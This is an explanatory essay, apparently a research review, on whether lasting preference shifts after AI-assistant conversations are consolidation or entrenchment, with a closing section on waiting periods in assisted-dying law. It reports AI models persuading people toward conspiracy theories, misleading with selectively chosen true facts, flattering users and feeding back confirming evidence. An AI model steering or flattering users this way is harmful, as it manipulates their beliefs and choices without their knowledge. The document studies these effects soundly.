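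Over the following two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while high ratings of discussed acts held roughly steady. This suggests that the chatbot's effect shrank, though Teng and colleagues take it as evidence that the persuasion lasted. The effect is the gap between the acts the chatbot discussed and similar acts it didn't, and that gap narrows if ratings of the undiscussed acts fall too. High ratings of the discussed acts fell by 0.67 points over the whole period. If those of the undiscussed acts fell by 0.4 points, the chatbot would be responsible for only 0.27 points. Its immediate effect was about 0.5 points, so the retained share would be 54%, not 134%. If high ratings of the undiscussed acts also fell by 0.67 points, none of the effect would remain.

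Teng and colleagues' results don't establish how much of the persuasion lasted. They tested the two intervals separately, but answering that question requires comparing the change from the first rating to the last for both kinds of act. For the low ratings, their check involved only about 20 people and found no significant difference over the two weeks. "Values" is also a broad term for ratings of eight acts, especially since the chatbot had no detectable overall effect after two weeks on how severely people wanted to punish the same behaviour.

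### When a coin toss picks the side

Random assignment avoids the difficulty in the Hong Kong experiment because it doesn't depend on what people thought beforehand. Suppose a large group of parents is evenly torn between light and heavy strollers, with an average rating of 50 out of 100, where higher ratings favor light ones. A coin toss decides which kind each parent's assistant argues for. The average moves to 60 among parents who hear the case for light strollers and to 40 among the others. A month later, the averages are 54 and 46.

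The groups were alike before the coin toss, so the toss accounts for the 8-point gap between them. Parents in both groups could truthfully say that their leaning had not changed for a month. If a month of stability showed that a view was a person's own, it would show this for both groups, including the parents who would have leaned the other way if the coin had landed differently.

The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Some parents heard the case for the stroller they would have chosen after weighing both sides, and others heard the case against it. If shifts are equally likely to last in both groups, the ratio is 1, and a lasting shift is no evidence that a parent now holds the view she would have reached by considering everything.

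The view may still be her own. Some parents may have had no settled answer to reach, and for them either stroller could be a considered choice. The argument also concerns only the shift in attitude. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment, AI persuasion accounted for only 1.9 points on a 100-point scale after several months, and the rest of each person's rating had other sources.

None of these experiments supports every part of the argument. Lin and colleagues moved similar voters in opposite directions, but their follow-up was too imprecise to show that both shifts lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues found longer-lasting effects, but persuaders in the 2026 experiment argued for only one side of each question, and the debaters had helped choose sides they expected to argue well.

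*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that an AI can move beliefs in either direction. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. From a starting average of about 55, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The researchers had to correct the chatbot's false claims straight afterwards for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

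### What if the arguments were good?

The natural reply is that a chatbot gives people reasons, whereas the prices in Yoon and Fong's experiments were random. If an assistant reminds the father of his stairs, he has a good reason to prefer a light stroller, even if a coin toss decided whether the assistant would mention them. Two people who hear different good arguments can reasonably move in opposite directions. And when a chatbot talks someone out of a false conspiracy theory, it is good if the change lasts.

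Not every lasting effect of persuasion is therefore manipulation, but each of these people heard the reasons on only one side. A father may go on preferring a light stroller for months because nobody has told him that light strollers tip over on kerbs.

The reply also depends on whether the chatbots' claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from their 2025 experiments and rated 81% accurate. But the most persuasive instructions, which told the model to provide plenty of information, also made some models less accurate. For a newer version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

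People seem to respond to anything that looks like evidence. In the 2026 experiment, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Someone who carefully weighs a false claim still hasn't taken in the relevant facts.

When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to stick to the truth, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. This supports the reply, since the instruction gave an advantage to the side that was usually right. However, part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. When it did, it still had 64% of its usual effect, often by selecting true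 facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim is therefore not enough to catch a misleading case, which can consist mostly of true statements.

To learn whether accuracy affects how long a shift lasts, researchers could randomly vary how accurate and complete a chatbot's case is, then compare how much of each shift remains months later. If the shifts produced by more accurate and complete cases lasted longer, a lasting shift would be some evidence that the arguments behind it were good. If all the shifts faded at the same rate, how long one lasted would not be evidence about the quality of the arguments.

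*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes conversations in which GPT-3.5 argued about legal kidney markets and free trade. Some of the overall change in attitudes remained after 18 weeks. In a second study, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People can reasonably keep a conclusion after forgetting the evidence, as most do with what they learned at school, but they will then find it hard to notice if the evidence was bad.

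### Beliefs, attitudes and personal preferences

Most of this research concerns beliefs and political attitudes, and its results may not carry over to personal preferences. A belief about the brain is true or false, so researchers can check whether a lasting change made it more accurate. An attitude toward a policy depends partly on facts and partly on values. The father's preference between strollers also depends on his back, stairs and habits, which a persuader may know nothing about.

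Personal preferences could be more or less durable than political attitudes. A person who changes her mind about immigration goes back to her usual news and friends, as the participants in Dallas did. A father who buys a stroller on an assistant's advice takes it home, and using it every day may show him that the assistant was wrong, or he may get used to it and never try the other kind. Lin and colleagues' measure comes closest to a preference because people compared two candidates, but choosing a president is very different from choosing something for oneself.

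Changes in attitude are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions, but found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. In the experiment with professional fundraisers, people who had talked to an AI model gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

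*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointments. Nobody had told the chatbot to persuade them, but it usually warned about medicines and recommended tests. Among patients with access, the share who had a test rose by 2.7 percentage points from 23%, and the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 points from 87%. In the following months, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test, which is 59% of the original increase, while the difference in prescriptions faded.

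Chen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, and doctors helped decide on every test and prescription. A patient might have a second test because the first one found something, so the rise in testing could last even if her preference about tests had not changed.

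## How can consolidation be told apart from entrenchment by an assistant?

Researchers who study persuasion know which way they told the chatbot to push, but a father who has talked to an assistant about strollers doesn't know whether it pushed him. If he still prefers a light one a month later, he can't tell from that whether his preference consolidated or the assistant entrenched it. The difference appears only when something besides time changes, such as the assistant, the options he can see or the reasons he hears.

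### Four routes to "light"

Suppose the assistant asks the father how he lives. He mentions his stairs, the assistant asks how often he will carry the stroller up them, and he lifts both models before deciding. This is consolidation, because his reason no longer depends on the assistant. He should give the same answer a month later with or without the assistant, and he should reconsider if he moves to the ground floor.

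Now suppose the assistant remarks that most parents in flats like a light stroller before he has told it anything. He starts from that suggestion and thinks of features that fit it, such as an easy fold, which is called anchoring. By the retest he may have drifted part of the way back, as people did after seeing random prices, or he may repeat "light" because he remembers the easy fold. If the assistant had opened differently, he would probably remember different features.

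Entrenchment requires reinforcement as well as an initial leaning. The father says he is leaning towards the light model, and the assistant agrees, adds five more reasons and asks him to sum up why light is right for him. Each time he restates his view he has more to defend, and he gets no practice in thinking about the other side. At the retest he says "light" and sounds very sure. He can be told apart from the father with the stairs only when he hears that the light model tips over on kerbs and dismisses this.

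A saved note that a user prefers light strollers is enough to cause lock-in. The assistant uses the note to filter what it shows him, he picks from those options, and the assistant saves his choice as further evidence of the preference. He will keep choosing light strollers as long as he shops through the assistant, but he might choose differently the first time he walks into a shop.

Several of these things can happen in a single conversation. An opening suggestion may anchor the father, his own summary may entrench the result, and the saved note may then keep him from seeing heavy strollers.

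### Suggestions that pull

People move towards what an AI system suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared people's first pathology assessments with the ones they made after seeing AI advice. On average they gave the advice a weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. They moved towards the advice whether it would improve or worsen their first assessment, and they relied on it somewhat more under time pressure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier work that also found stronger anchoring when people had less time.

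Someone who can't tell when a medical AI model is wrong may do well to move halfway towards its advice, because the model, unlike a random price, is often right. To show that a suggestion had an arbitrary effect, researchers have to vary it independently of the truth.

Experiments can test whether an assistant shifts people's opinions by comparing people who write with and without one. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that suggested text as they wrote, configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote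 without AI, and were more likely to say in a later survey that they held that opinion.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extends this work to 2,582 people and to subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that attitudes shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who used none of the suggestions. Three-quarters of participants found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Interactive suggestions had a stronger effect than the same suggestions shown as static text, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. Warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce it.

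*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how people can keep control of every sentence and still reach a view they wouldn't have reached alone. The study's writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already chosen which ideas they saw. A father who accepts "easy to carry" and rejects "looks modern" has judged both suggestions for himself, but he hasn't considered "steadier on gravel" because it never came up.

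These studies measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they show that suggestions can change people's views, but not how long the new views last.

### Does agreement entrench?

An assistant that agrees with someone can raise their confidence without giving them a better reason. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people chose a diagnosis for each of several cases, then received AI advice that confirmed or contradicted it. People almost never revised a diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Among those who kept their first diagnosis, the change in confidence was about a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed than when it disagreed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer from an AI that the researchers had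 biased. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

It is reasonable to become more confident when an independent source agrees, but not when the source agrees *because* of what the person said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically for someone who updates their beliefs correctly but doesn't realise that a chatbot has picked its examples to fit their hypothesis.

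Suppose the father thinks it equally likely that 70% of parents prefer light strollers or that only 30% do. The assistant shows him five reviews, and all five praise light models. If the assistant picked them at random, they would be (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69, times as likely under the first hypothesis, and he should be almost 99% sure of it. If it picked them because he had said he was leaning towards light, he would have seen five such reviews either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should stay at 50%. If he mistakes these selected reviews for random ones, he can reason soundly and still become almost 99% sure. In the study's experiment, where people tried to discover a rule, default chatbots had much the same effect as chatbots that the researchers had told to provide confirming examples.

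In the largest experiment on choices, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) found that chatting with an AI model moved people away from their initial leanings. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, people chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with a more flattering version or had no chat, and then made their final choice. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, yet the chat narrowed the gap between people leaning opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

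The more flattering version narrowed the gap less, so flattery had some effect, but even this version didn't push people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the conversations outweighed the flattery. In support of this explanation, people who chatted with the ordinary model were somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

But people also became more confident, even in tasks that depended on their own preferences. A chatbot that drew everyone towards its own answer would also bring the two sides together, and might make them more confident. So the experiment counts against the assumption that agreeable assistants entrench first leanings, but it doesn't show that people ended up with considered preferences. People also made their final choices in the same session, so the experiment can't show how long the changes lasted.

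A reflection aid can leave people less settled. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the conversations from a trial in which young adults reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in writing. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. The researchers had told the agent to challenge people gently and not to be overly agreeable, but it praised them in about half of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the participants never received a challenge.

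If praise without challenge were enough to entrench a plan, these people should have ended up more committed than the writers. Nepal and colleagues found no link between praise and any outcome, but people whom the agent asked more often to settle on an option reported more doubt at the end. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt, because the agent tended to ask again when someone hesitated, so people who were already unsure would have received more requests.

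### Preferences fed back to their owners

The most developed account of lock-in, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), concerns whole populations. It defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. It proposes that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to people and then learn from the result. People count their own opinions twice, because they take the model's answer as independent evidence when it partly reflects what people like them had already said.

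In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from an AI adviser, which in turn learns from them. Whether the group reaches the truth depends on one product:

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust here is the weight one party gives to the other's stated belief, where 1 means taking it at face value. If the product is above 1, the loop amplifies itself and the group becomes confident in a false answer, even though everyone keeps making new observations. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

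For one father and one assistant, the number of people is 1, so lock-in requires the two levels of trust to multiply to more than 1. The father or the assistant, or both, would have to give the other's stated belief more than its full weight. In this model, a private loop is therefore harder to lock in than a collective one. But the father in the model keeps getting his own fresh evidence. An assistant that also hides heavy strollers cuts off that evidence, so lock-in could happen with much less trust. Preferences also differ from the unknown quantity in the model because they may have no single right answer.

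Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people who consulted an authority on questions such as whether population decline is good. The authority formed its view from theirs. Opinions converged towards one extreme or the other on all four topics. The simulations show how such a loop might work, but they are weak evidence about real people because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority.

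They examined a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards each time a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

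Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and ask for randomised trials. Even a clear fall in variety would be hard to interpret, because people may raise fewer subjects once they learn what a tool is good for. For example, a father who stops asking about strollers may still care which one he has.

### Tests that separate the causes

A useful test changes something that should matter to one process and not to another. The table shows what each process predicts.

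| Test | Consolidation | Anchoring | Entrenchment | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different assistant or opening suggestion from the start | Mostly the same choices | Choices follow the opening suggestion | Choices follow the side that the assistant reinforced | Choices follow what the assistant saves and shows |
| Assistant absent and its memory off | Preference holds | Preference may hold or partly fade | Preference holds | Preference loosens as alternatives return |
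| A new strong reason against the preference | Person weighs it and may change | Person moves, perhaps not far enough | Person hardly moves | Person may change once the reason reaches them |
| An irrelevant change of wording | Little effect | Answer may shift, especially with a new starting point | Little effect | Little effect while the assistant supplies the options |
| Reasons rebuilt from scratch | Person can explain both sides and reach the same answer | Reasons fit the first suggestion | Reasons are one-sided, often the same list as before | Reasons are thin, or amount to habit |
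| Variety across users | Choices vary with people's needs | Choices cluster around a shared suggestion | Users hold firmly to whichever side the assistant reinforced | Choices narrow over time |

Turning off the assistant is the best way to detect lock-in, but it can't separate consolidation from entrenchment, because the preference should persist in either case. To tell them apart, researchers need to give people a strong reason against their preference and see whether they change their minds. Someone who dismisses the reason may have found it weak, so researchers also need to know how often it changes the minds of people who formed their preference without an assistant. If the news about kerbs changes the minds of 40% of parents who thought about strollers on their own and 15% of those who used an assistant, the assistant's users look entrenched. They might also have already heard about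 kerbs and taken them into account, which researchers can check by reading the conversations.

Asking people to rebuild their reasons can mislead, because people in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. It helps to also ask for the best case against the choice and what would change their mind. A father who can say he would take the heavy model if he lived beside a gravel track has probably thought about more than his assistant's list.

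Variety in users' preferences is a clue only when researchers know something about their needs. If nearly all parents in a tower block without a lift choose light strollers, they may all have noticed the stairs. If parents in bungalows choose light strollers just as often after using the same assistant, the stairs don't explain the choice.

### A trial with opposed assistants

A trial could measure this influence directly by giving similar people assistants that lean in opposite directions. It would randomly divide people who face the same choice between A and B into four arms:

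- No aid. People spend the time on an unrelated task.
- Reflection alone. They answer written questions about what matters to them, with no suggestions.
- An assistant tilted towards A. It asks the same questions, but opens with A and gives more reasons for it.
- An assistant tilted towards B, which does the same for B.

Both assistants should use the same model, talk for about the same time and say only true things. Otherwise one of them might win because it was more fluent or less honest. Everyone chooses between A and B at the end of the session.

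A month later, the researchers ask everyone again with the assistant absent, its memory off and the order of the options changed. They record that answer before presenting a strong new reason, because the reason may change the preference they are trying to measure. They should also follow up with people who stopped using the assistant, since those who disliked its advice may be the most likely to leave. At the end, everyone should hear the full case for both options.

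Comparing reflection alone with no aid shows whether thinking makes the preference more stable. Comparing the two assistants shows how many people's choices depend on the tilt. Comparing each assistant with reflection alone shows which one moved people further from the choices they would have reached by thinking on their own.

The tilt is a tool for measuring influence, but commercial assistants may not favour a fixed option. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary model tends to favour whatever the user already leans towards. Such an assistant would push some people towards A and others towards B, so this influence would not show up in a comparison between fixed tilts. Researchers could detect it by randomly varying whether the assistant learns the person's first leaning before giving reasons.

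### An invented result

The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Arm | Same answer at both askings | Choosing A at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 75% | 55% |
| Reflection alone | 82% | 58% |
| Assistant tilted towards A | 90% | 65% |
| Assistant tilted towards B | 90% | 45% |

Retest agreement rose from 75% to 90% with both assistants, but the last column shows that many of those steady answers depended on which assistant people happened to get. The middle column alone therefore can't show whether the assistants had helped people make up their minds.

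To see how many, consider what each person would choose at follow-up after each assistant. Some would choose A after either assistant, and some would choose B after either. Others would follow the tilt. A few might do the opposite of what the assistant wanted, perhaps because they resent a sales pitch. The two groups of people who would choose A are therefore:

after the tilt towards A: always A + followers = 65%

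after the tilt towards B: always A + contrarians = 45%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives followers − contrarians = 20%. The share of contrarians can't be negative, so at least 20% of people are followers, who would have chosen differently with the other assistant. If 5% were contrarians, 25% would be followers, and the choices of 30% would depend on the assistant. That share could be as high as 90%, in the unlikely case that 55% were followers and 35% contrarians.

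Random slips don't undermine the minimum, because people will misspeak or waver in both arms, which shouldn't by itself produce a gap. Chance differences between the groups could produce one, and with 200 people in each arm, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 points.

The same subtraction works for the other arms. Since 58% chose A after reflecting alone and 45% did after talking to the assistant that favoured B, at least 13% of the people who talked to that assistant would have chosen differently if they had reflected alone. The minimum for the other assistant is 7%.

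A gap of 20 points shows that the assistant influenced people's choices, but not that a fifth of people are entrenched. Some may have had no settled preference, and others may have heard a good reason from one assistant that the other left out. The new reason at the end of the trial helps separate these cases. Suppose it changes the minds of 40% of the people who chose A after reflecting alone, but only 15% of those who chose A after hearing the case for it. The second group should be easier to persuade, because it probably includes people the assistant had only just won over. Its lower rate of change would make entrenchment the more likely explanation.

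### Why a gap of zero would not prove independence

If the trial had found that 55% of people chose A after either assistant, that would not show that people had made up their own minds, because people who follow the assistant's tilt and people who go against it cancel out in the averages. If 15% did each, the gap would be zero, but the assistant would still have determined the choices of 30%.

Both assistants could also influence people in the same way, for example by asking about weight but never mentioning kerbs, or by treating price as the main consideration. The two arms would then agree, and both could differ from reflection alone. If the written questions had the same flaw, all three arms would agree and the trial wouldn't reveal it.

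A gap of zero may mean only that the tilt was too weak to notice or the choice too easy. Nearly everyone would pick the same patient in the easy kidney pairs whatever an assistant said, so those picks are no evidence of how the assistant affects hard choices. With 200 people per arm, an observed gap of zero is also compatible with a true gap of about 10 points in either direction. A gap of zero is most reassuring when the trial is large, the choice is hard, people paid real attention to the tilted reasons, and the results match those for reflection alone.

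### Choosing to talk to an AI again

An assistant could plausibly shape people's preference for using an assistant. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to an AI made even people who had first asked for a human more willing to choose an AI next time.

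This resembles the trial with opposed assistants, and the same subtraction implies that at least 24.6% of people would have stated a different preference if they had talked to the other partner. The figure is approximate because the assignment wasn't perfectly random. People who couldn't be matched with a human partner within three minutes were moved to the AI, and the researchers excluded more conversations from the human group because of dropouts, technical problems and short exchanges.

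Much of the change could be consolidation. People rated the AI's emotional support about a point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. People who had wanted a human but got an AI came to rate its support as highly as those who chose the AI had expected to. They had learned something relevant from experience.

But each person tried only one partner. People who talked to a human found humans less judgmental than they had expected, so an enjoyable conversation with either partner seems to have drawn people back to that partner. The human partners were also strangers who had taken on the role of listener a few minutes earlier. They wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. Someone who comes to prefer an AI to a stranger like that may still prefer a friend to the AI. Letting people try both partners in random order would show whether they keep the preference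 once they can compare the two.

Shi and colleagues recognised that a choice made straight after a conversation may not last. They therefore also analysed a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to talk about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

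The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Preference for an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended group, but hardly changed in the impersonal group (20.2% to 19.0%). Daily chatbot use therefore doesn't explain the shift unless people use the chatbot for something personal.

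The last survey was on day 28, at the end of the month of daily use, and there was no follow-up after people stopped. A preference based on what people had learned should outlast the daily conversations, while one that came from using ChatGPT every day should fade as they went back to talking to friends. A retest two months later could have helped distinguish the two, though people who chose to keep using ChatGPT would complicate it. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who dropped out may have liked the conversations less.

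### What researchers have tried so far

No published trial appears to have compared no aid, reflection alone and two opposed assistants, with a later retest. Jakesch and colleagues tested assistants tilted in opposite directions and included a group that wrote without AI, but measured opinions only once. Lin and colleagues followed voters for more than a month after they talked to opposing chatbots, but had no group that reflected alone. The career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed compared an AI agent with written reflection and followed people for a month, but had no unaided group or tilted agent.

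*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) comes closest to the untilted half of the design. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with no support, after answering written questions, or in conversation with an AI coach. Two weeks later, people who had used the coach reported more progress than those with no support, but not significantly more than those who had answered written questions. The coach made people feel more accountable for their goals but did not measurably improve how well the goals fit their interests and values.

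That pattern would matter in a study of stable preferences, because people who feel answerable to a coach have a reason to stick to a goal whether or not it is the right one. But at follow-up, Schimpf and colleagues reminded people of their goals and asked about progress. They didn't ask people to choose again, so the trial can't show whether the coach made anyone's preferences more stable.

In trials like these, researchers also follow up on a date that suits them, which may be long before or after anything has tested the preference. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE that could help with this. It asks people to rate a chatbot's answer when they receive it, and again when it detects a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. People can also choose to share their browsing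 between the two ratings, which may show whether they looked at alternatives.

In a two-week test with eight people, BITE collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust in the answer had changed in 40 pairs, falling in 32 of them. Some people had tried the advice or checked it against another source. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer existed. The sample is tiny, most of the conversations were about homework, and ratings that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise.

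BITE tracks people's opinions of the chatbot's answers, not their choices between options. A version for preferences could ask the father to choose between strollers after his conversation, and again after the delivery email arrived or he had searched for reviews elsewhere. BITE currently shows people the earlier exchange when it asks for the second rating. The new version would need to hide that exchange until he had answered. Otherwise, he might repeat "light" simply because he had just read it.

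## When should anyone wait to see whether a preference lasts?

A researcher who retests a preference loses little if the result is unclear, but more is at stake when lawmakers use a similar test to decide what someone may do. Several places that allow assisted dying make patients ask more than once, or wait between asking and dying, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### Asking more than once to die

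Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in effect since 1997, lets doctors prescribe a lethal drug to adults who have six months or less to live. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients must ask aloud twice, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing before two witnesses. At least 48 hours must pass between the written request and the prescription. Patients can withdraw at any time, and the doctor offers them a chance to do so at the end of the 15 days. Since 2020, patients whom doctors don't expect to live through a waiting period have been exempt from it.

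In the Australian state of Victoria, at least nine days must pass between a patient's first and final requests for voluntary assisted dying. This minimum will fall to five days on 19 April 2027, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*.

Canada instead normally requires patients to confirm their consent immediately before a doctor or nurse practitioner helps them die. Patients also used to have to wait ten days after signing a request, unless they were about to die or lose the capacity to decide. Parliament removed that wait in 2021 for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, according to Justice Canada's *Canada's medical assistance in dying (MAID) law*. It also opened assisted dying to people who aren't near death, but their assessment must take at least 90 days. In April 2026, Alberta passed a law limiting assisted dying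 to adults who are likely to die within 12 months, according to the Evangelical Fellowship of Canada's *Alberta Bill 18, Safeguards for Last Resort Termination of Life Act* (2026).

The Netherlands sets no fixed wait for assisted dying. Its 2002 law requires the doctor to consult an independent colleague and to be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered. The doctor may take months of repeated requests as evidence of this, but the law doesn't require repetition. Oregon and Victoria require patients to repeat the request as well.

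Lawmakers have mostly shortened these waits for people close to death. A 15-day wait amounts to a refusal for someone with ten days to live. Such patients are common. In Oregon in 2025, 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions (30%) were exempt from the wait, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). Victoria's government said its changes would bring the state into line with others and give more people access "without added barriers", in Premier of Victoria's *A Vote For Compassion And Dignity As VAD Laws Pass* (2025). But a 2025 Oregon bill to cut the wait from 15 days to seven never left committee, according to Oregon Right to Life's *Lethal Drug Prescriptions Rose Another 4% in 2025*. That group opposes assisted dying, and its supporters campaigned against the bill.

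### Cooling-off periods for shoppers

Consumer law more often lets people act first and change their minds later. In the European Union, people can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days after delivery without giving a reason. In the United States, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes.

A cooling-off period lets the father test his choice, which a wait before buying doesn't. If he orders a light stroller online, he has 14 days to lift it, fold it and see whether it fits in his hall. A patient waiting for an assisted death can think, talk to people and learn about other kinds of care, but she can't test her choice and then reverse it.

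The two arrangements also have different defaults. In Oregon, nothing happens unless the patient asks again, whereas the father's purchase stands unless he returns the stroller. He may keep one he doesn't want because he forgot the deadline or couldn't face repacking the box, so an unreturned stroller is weaker evidence of a lasting preference than a second request.

### How wishes change near death

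In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999), Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues followed 168 cancer patients in palliative care. Twice a day, the patients marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line. Marks made 12 hours apart typically differed by less than 10 mm, as did marks made 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 mm over 12 hours, 49 mm over a week and 68 mm over 30 days.

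Imprecise marking partly explains the largest changes. Suppose a patient's will to live never changes, but her marks have a random error with a standard deviation of 7 mm. If she marked the line twice a day for a month, her typical 12-hour change would be about 7 mm and her largest about 25 mm. Error of that size could explain much of the 33 mm change but far less of the 68 mm change, so some patients' will to live probably did rise or fall a great deal. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being best predicted the strength of patients' will to live, and their relative importance changed over time.

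Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000), in *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide*, asked terminally ill Americans whether they had seriously considered asking for help to die, which is closer to the preference the laws are about than a weak will to live is. They interviewed 988 patients, and interviewed the survivors again two to six months later. Of the 620 who answered both times, 71 had seriously considered it at the first interview and 64 at the second. The total hardly changed, but only 35 people were in both counts. Another 36 had lost interest and 29 had gained it.

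Almost 90% of the 620 people gave the same answer twice, mostly because so many said "no" both times. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.46. For a doctor whose patient is considering assisted death, the more useful figure is that about half of those who had been considering it no longer were a few months later.

Emanuel and colleagues concluded that Oregon's waiting period is an important safeguard. Their results support some kind of check, but they don't show that 15 days is long enough, because the average gap between interviews was 125 days. If people lose interest at a constant rate, and half do so in 125 days, about 8% would lose interest within Oregon's 15 days, 5% within Victoria's nine, 3% within five and 40% within Canada's 90. These are rough guesses. A bad mood may lift within days, which would make short waits more useful than estimated here, and people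 who have made a formal request are probably steadier than those who have only considered one.

A firm wish can also appear late. Of the 256 patients whose carers described their deaths, one died by assisted suicide, one attempted suicide and one repeatedly asked for someone to end her life. None of the three had been considering it at the first interview. But the family of the woman who kept asking described her as ambivalent, so even repeated requests don't always come from a settled preference.

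### What a wait catches, and whom it harms

Waiting works best against passing moods and hasty decisions. Suppose a woman wants to die on one day in ten, at random, and makes her first request on such a day. Fifteen days later, there is a 90% chance that she will not want to ask again. But Oregon's 15-day wait between requests is a minimum, so she can make her second request on any later day, and she will have to wait only about ten more days on average before she wants to die again. The law requires two requests, but it doesn't require her to have wanted to die throughout the time between them.

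Waiting does little about causes that last longer than the wait. If the woman's bad spells go on for two months, she will probably still want to die on day 15. The same is true if her family keeps telling her that she is a burden. In Emanuel and colleagues' study, patients with depressive symptoms had about five times the odds of newly considering assisted death, although the estimate is very imprecise. Oregon requires doctors to refer patients for a psychological examination if they think a disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, and in 2025 they referred two patients. They may not have missed anyone, since many people with depressive symptoms can still make sound decisions, but a second request wouldn't have identified patients who couldn't.

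A wait also protects only the people who have to complete it. In testimony published by the Parliament of Canada (2026), a man's child said that his providers reclassified him as near death halfway through his 90-day assessment and that he received a lethal injection three days later. This is one relative's account, but it shows how much can depend on which set of rules applies.

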